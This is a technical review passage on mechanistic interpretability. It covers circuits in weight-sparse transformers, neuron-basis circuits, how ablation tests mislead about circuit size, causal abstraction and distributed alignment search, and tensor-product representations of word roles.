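In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models with few enough connections for people to trace. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so a concept is less likely to be spread across many neurons.

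The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while they held every other node at its average value. A node is a neuron or one channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

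Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that performed equally well on code in general. Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

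1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for positions where the first neuron is positive. It copies the value of the second neuron from there, and the sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

The first neuron determines where the head attends and the second determines what it copies, so this explanation covers the whole attention step, whereas attribution graphs that freeze attention leave part of it out. This task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so a description that fits this task may be incomplete.

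The researchers used a second circuit to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among forty give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten. The researchers therefore expected the model to miss the second closing bracket in long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way.

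*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in weight-sparse transformers, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

These circuits need no learned dictionary, so they have no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. But they explain a model designed to be interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. They don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Larger circuits are also somewhat less clear. The bracket counter's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the researchers' description add 1,217.

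To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activations from one to the other. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one, which became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so explaining a dense model this way reintroduces reconstruction error.

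### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Neurons can be found without training a dictionary, so they don't change with a dictionary's seed. The objection to them was that each behaviour would involve too many. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, each of which mixes all of the MLP's neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status compared with these mixtures.

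They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE circuits. The model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and fixed the others at their averages. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, as Marks and colleagues had:

faithfulness = (circuit − all fixed) / (full model − all fixed)

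If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron fixed and 4.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. Another test fixed only the circuit's neurons, which should remove the preference.

Circuits of neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits made from MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when the researchers used a common gradient-based method to estimate effects. The gap closed when the researchers switched to a method that holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant, much as an attribution graph does. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't need because neurons leave no error.

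This undercuts one of the main arguments for SAEs, at least on this benchmark. It also fits the finding by Shabalin and Piotrowski that transcoders match an MLP's responses mostly through latents that nearly copy single neurons. But the result concerns the number of units, and the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to understand. The circuits also leave attention heads running as usual, so they explain only what the MLPs contribute. The connections are far from sparse in absolute terms. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

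Labeling the neurons is also a problem. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

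However, the automatic description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and that of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Both descriptions make sense to someone who already knows the answer, but nobody would guess from them what role the neurons play here. The other 234 neurons had less helpful descriptions or none that fitted the explanation.

### How small a circuit really is

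Gao and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both measured a circuit by fixing everything outside it at once. Bushnaq and colleagues show how misleading this can be. On the prompt "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest subcomponents that predict "her", once with everything else simply removed and once with adversarial ablations as well:

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 6 kept | Probability of "her" with 150 kept |
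|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging strengths found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The roles of the six subcomponents are easy to describe. Some carry the information that "princess" is female forward to "lost", and the others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. On their own, they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. The full model also has pathways that favour other words, and it has to suppress them. Removing everything except the six subcomponents removes both those pathways and whatever suppresses them.

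A second example partly answers the objection that no real input produces the most damaging combination of ablations. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. The circuit for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. When everything outside the circuit is off, removing the subcomponents that the second attention layer uses to write its output leaves the probability at about 1. Removing the same subcomponents from the full model lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. They would seem unnecessary under the simple test, but the full model relies on them.

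Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. They also checked, as Arora and colleagues did for neurons, that deleting a circuit from the intact model badly damages the model's performance. This shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that the rest of the model plays no part.

Researchers haven't agreed on how strict the test should be. VPD's decomposition withstands a short search for damaging ablations, but after 320 search steps the model's predictions barely resemble the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. Without an agreed standard, we can't compare how simple the underlying computation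 is by counting 9 edges in one model, 200 neurons in another and 150 subcomponents in a third.

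## Variables of a higher-level algorithm as units

In causal abstraction, a researcher first writes down an algorithm that could explain the model's behaviour, then looks for parts of the model that behave like the algorithm's variables. The unit is whatever part matches a variable, which could be one neuron, a group of neurons or a subspace. With methods that produce latents, regions or subcomponents, the researcher instead divides up the model first and then investigates what the pieces do.

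### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, the first sum, which is 3 for (1 + 2) + 3 and 9 for (4 + 5) + 6. To test whether some part of the network carries the first sum, the researcher runs the network on both inputs, then reruns it on the first input with that part's activation replaced by its activation from the second. If it does, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. This test is called an interchange intervention, and the first input is called the base and the second the source.

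An output of 12 rules out some alternatives but not all of them. An algorithm that adds the last two numbers first would have the value 5 + 6 = 11 in the source, and 1 + 11 is also 12. A source that ends in 7 separates the two algorithms:

| What the swapped part carries | Output with source (4 + 5) + 6 | Output with source (4 + 5) + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 13 |
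| Total | 15 | 16 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including some for which rival algorithms predict different outputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) formally defines constructive abstraction. Each variable in the algorithm gets a set of neurons and a rule that translates their values into a value of the variable. The sets can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if every intervention on these sets has the same effect, after translation, as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

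In one of their examples, a small network checks whether two binary inputs x and y are equal. One neuron computes ReLU(x − y) and another computes ReLU(y − x). Both are zero exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair represents the variable "equal". Neither neuron represents it alone. The first, for example, is also zero when x is 0 and y is 1. Assigning each variable a separate set of neurons matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

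### Learning where a variable is

In a language model, a variable may lie along directions that cut across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns those directions. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and the method then repeats three steps:

1. It runs the model on a base and a source and rotates both activations into new coordinates.
2. It replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back and lets the model finish.
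3. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer.

The model's own weights never change. If P is the projection onto the learned subspace, each swap produces the activation

base + P(source − base)

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new base-source pairs for which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts. The unsupervised subspace methods choose their units without using the variable, whereas DAS searches for a subspace where interventions produce the outputs predicted by a particular hypothesis.

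Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied DAS to Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and it outputs the other name. In this example, the giver, Kristi, was mentioned second. If the experimenters swap in the variable's value from a sentence whose giver was mentioned first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead.

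The fully trained model with 410 million parameters scored close to 100% under DAS. As a control, the researchers repeated the search on versions of the model from earlier in training, including one with random weights. The DAS score roughly followed the model's accuracy at the task, as we would expect if DAS found a variable that training had created. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the learned rotation may have supplied part of the solution itself.

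### When almost any algorithm fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. A researcher could use any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network if five conditions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different activations.
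- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. If each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the required output. In the addition example, such a map could make both orders of adding appear correct, whichever one the network used.

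To test whether training can produce such maps in practice, the researchers replaced the rotation with reversible neural networks. On the sentences about two people, these maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

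A smaller experiment shows how more powerful maps affect claims about where a network stores a variable. The researchers trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of vectors and output true if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. With rotations, the variables recording whether each pair matched were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network had already combined them. With the more powerful maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Such maps also scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network. But for an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first vector, their accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

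### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only rotations as maps. This still permits units such as the weekday circle, because DAS can learn the plane that contains it. But it assumes that the model stores variables in flat subspaces, so researchers can't use the method to test whether it does. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend rotations when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

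Another reply is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, maps built from reversible networks failed, which suggests that they had memorised names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that we should decide which maps to allow by considering generalisation and prediction. But it is hard to say how new the cases must be, because the same kind of map had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights.

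Linear maps can fail too, for a different reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but no later component reads it. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb direction's value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, then "The man next to the counter" has the values (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (2, −1).

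A learned direction halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2, mixes them. Swapping the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The verb reading is now positive, so the model predicts "are". The model does not use the subject's gender to determine the number of the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does.

Two simple checks would expose the mistake in this example: without any swap, the model predicts "is" after both phrases, and changing the gender neuron alone has no effect. A false variable that also predicts the ordinary outputs would be harder to catch. The researchers report that DAS found such variables in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a variable.

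### Binding a word to its role

Some variables need more than a subspace of their own. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so summing one vector per word gives the same result for both. Adding latents for "subject" and "object" doesn't help, because both sentences have a subject and an object. The sum must also encode which word has which role.

The problem arises wherever a single activation has to hold several words, which often happens after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small decoders on the activation at the full stop in seven language models. From that activation alone, the decoders could reconstruct simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" without error.

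One solution is to give a dictionary separate latents for "dog as subject" and "dog as object". Another, which McCoy and colleagues test, is to multiply. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The full representation is

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where the matrix W and the offset b fit the products into the model's activation space.

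For example, let "dog" be (2, 1) and "man" (1, 3), with (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object. Leaving out "bites", which contributes the same to both sentences, and the final step with W and b, the sums are:

| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (3, 4) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 4) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

We can read the subject back from the products. In the first sentence, the average of the first two numbers is 2 and the average of the last two is 1, which gives (2, 1), or "dog". The same calculation on the second sentence gives (1, 3), or "man".

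Separate latents for every combination of word and role could hold the same information, but 10,000 words and 20 roles would require 200,000 latents, compared with 10,020 word and role vectors plus one shared W and b. McCoy and colleagues doubt that a model would learn so many unrelated directions. However, researchers have already trained dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, so the number alone isn't enough to rule out separate latents.

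### Fitting and editing the products

To fit the products to a model, McCoy and colleagues first choose the fillers and roles. They then train the vectors, W, and b to match the model's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the model's activations with these approximations and check whether the model still answers correctly.

Their largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the variable part of the prompt with approximations. Each token's approximation contained that token and all earlier ones, with roles designed for the task, such as "adjective that describes the object". Average accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. Giving every word the same role, or including only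 the current token, worked less well.

They then edited parts of the representation by subtracting one product and adding another. For instance, they replaced the product for 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average accuracy was 90.3%. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's activation, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited later tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several positions.

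These edits are stronger evidence than an equally high DAS score would be, because DAS trains its map on the results of the swaps, whereas McCoy and colleagues fitted their vectors only to activations and tested the edits afterwards. The formula is also restrictive enough to fail with some choices of roles. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it fitted poorly when roles were positions counted from the left, but reproduced the networks' behaviour almost perfectly when positions were counted from both ends.

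Another experiment tested whether the model combines words and roles by a general rule. The researchers left out certain pairs, such as "scientist" as the subject, when they fitted the vectors, and then tested sentences that contained those pairs. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the fit would contain no information about the missing ones. With three missing pairs, the best strategy would then be to put the three leftover words in the three empty places at random, which is right one time in six. On five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic, the fitted formula did much better than such guessing when several pairs were missing.

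This is good evidence that the model systematically combines word and role, but it doesn't show that the model multiplies vectors. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the activations but leave open how the model builds it. Several other schemes for joining fillers to roles are special cases of their formula, so a good fit can't distinguish between them. A rich set of roles can also imitate a simpler set that the model uses. Finally, someone has to propose the roles in advance, which is much easier for a syllogism than for ordinary conversation.

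The result is mixed for sparse features. A person can still understand words and roles separately, and one rule covers all their combinations. But a word's contribution to the activation depends on its role, so a list of active words, even with their strengths, leaves out part of what the model represents.

### From concepts to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) that safety requires more than a list of concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers need to know the proposition, the complete thought that the concepts form.

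They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system that represents lenders as often refusing loans to some group might have a model of the world in which this happens, have this as its goal, or be working through a hypothetical case. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify both the proposition and the attitude propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals, probabilities and other propositional attitudes.

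He uses these words broadly, so that the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70, although few people would say it believes or wants anything. He also separates attitudes that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. A log of activations alone would not show the inactive attitudes until something triggered them.

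Role-filler products help with the first half of this project because they can represent who does what to whom, but they don't represent the attitude, such as whether that content is a goal or a belief. To show that a representation of "the door is open" works as a goal, a researcher would have to show that it leads the system to choose actions that open the door. If it works as a belief, it should instead lead the system to act as though the door were already open. These are causal claims, so testing them calls for an algorithm with separate variables for goals and beliefs, and for interventions that change one without the other.

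Philosophers knew about the problem of overly permissive maps long before DAS. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an early proposal held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Many philosophers then concluded from "triviality arguments" that such matches were too easy to find. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the results with reversible networks show that matches are again too easy to find when the choice of parts is flexible enough.

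### Several mechanisms for the same evidence

Joshi and colleagues describe the general difficulty using equivalence classes, which are sets of explanations that can't be distinguished with the available evidence. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, testing only the source (4 + 5) + 6 can't distinguish the two orders of adding, but testing the source that ends in 7 can. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which of the two a direction represents.

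Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the point to SAE latents in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that these features are "underdetermined" as mechanisms because different dictionaries can describe the same activations. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing whether smaller or larger units explain the behaviour better.

They also ask for evidence at each step from information to mechanism. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a control for the step from what a probe can read to what the model uses. The control compares the effect of moving an activation along the probe's direction with the effect of an equal move along a direction fitted to shuffled labels. If the two effects are the same size, the probe has shown only that the information is present.

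Even a real effect doesn't show what role the variable plays. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change also disturbs other circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does. Language models can behave similarly, because later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. To establish a role, researchers have to say what operation a part performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not.

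This advice applies to an algorithm's variables as much as to latents, but variables may be more stable. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components implementing it changed. An explanation in terms of variables could still hold after such changes when a list of latents or neurons would not.
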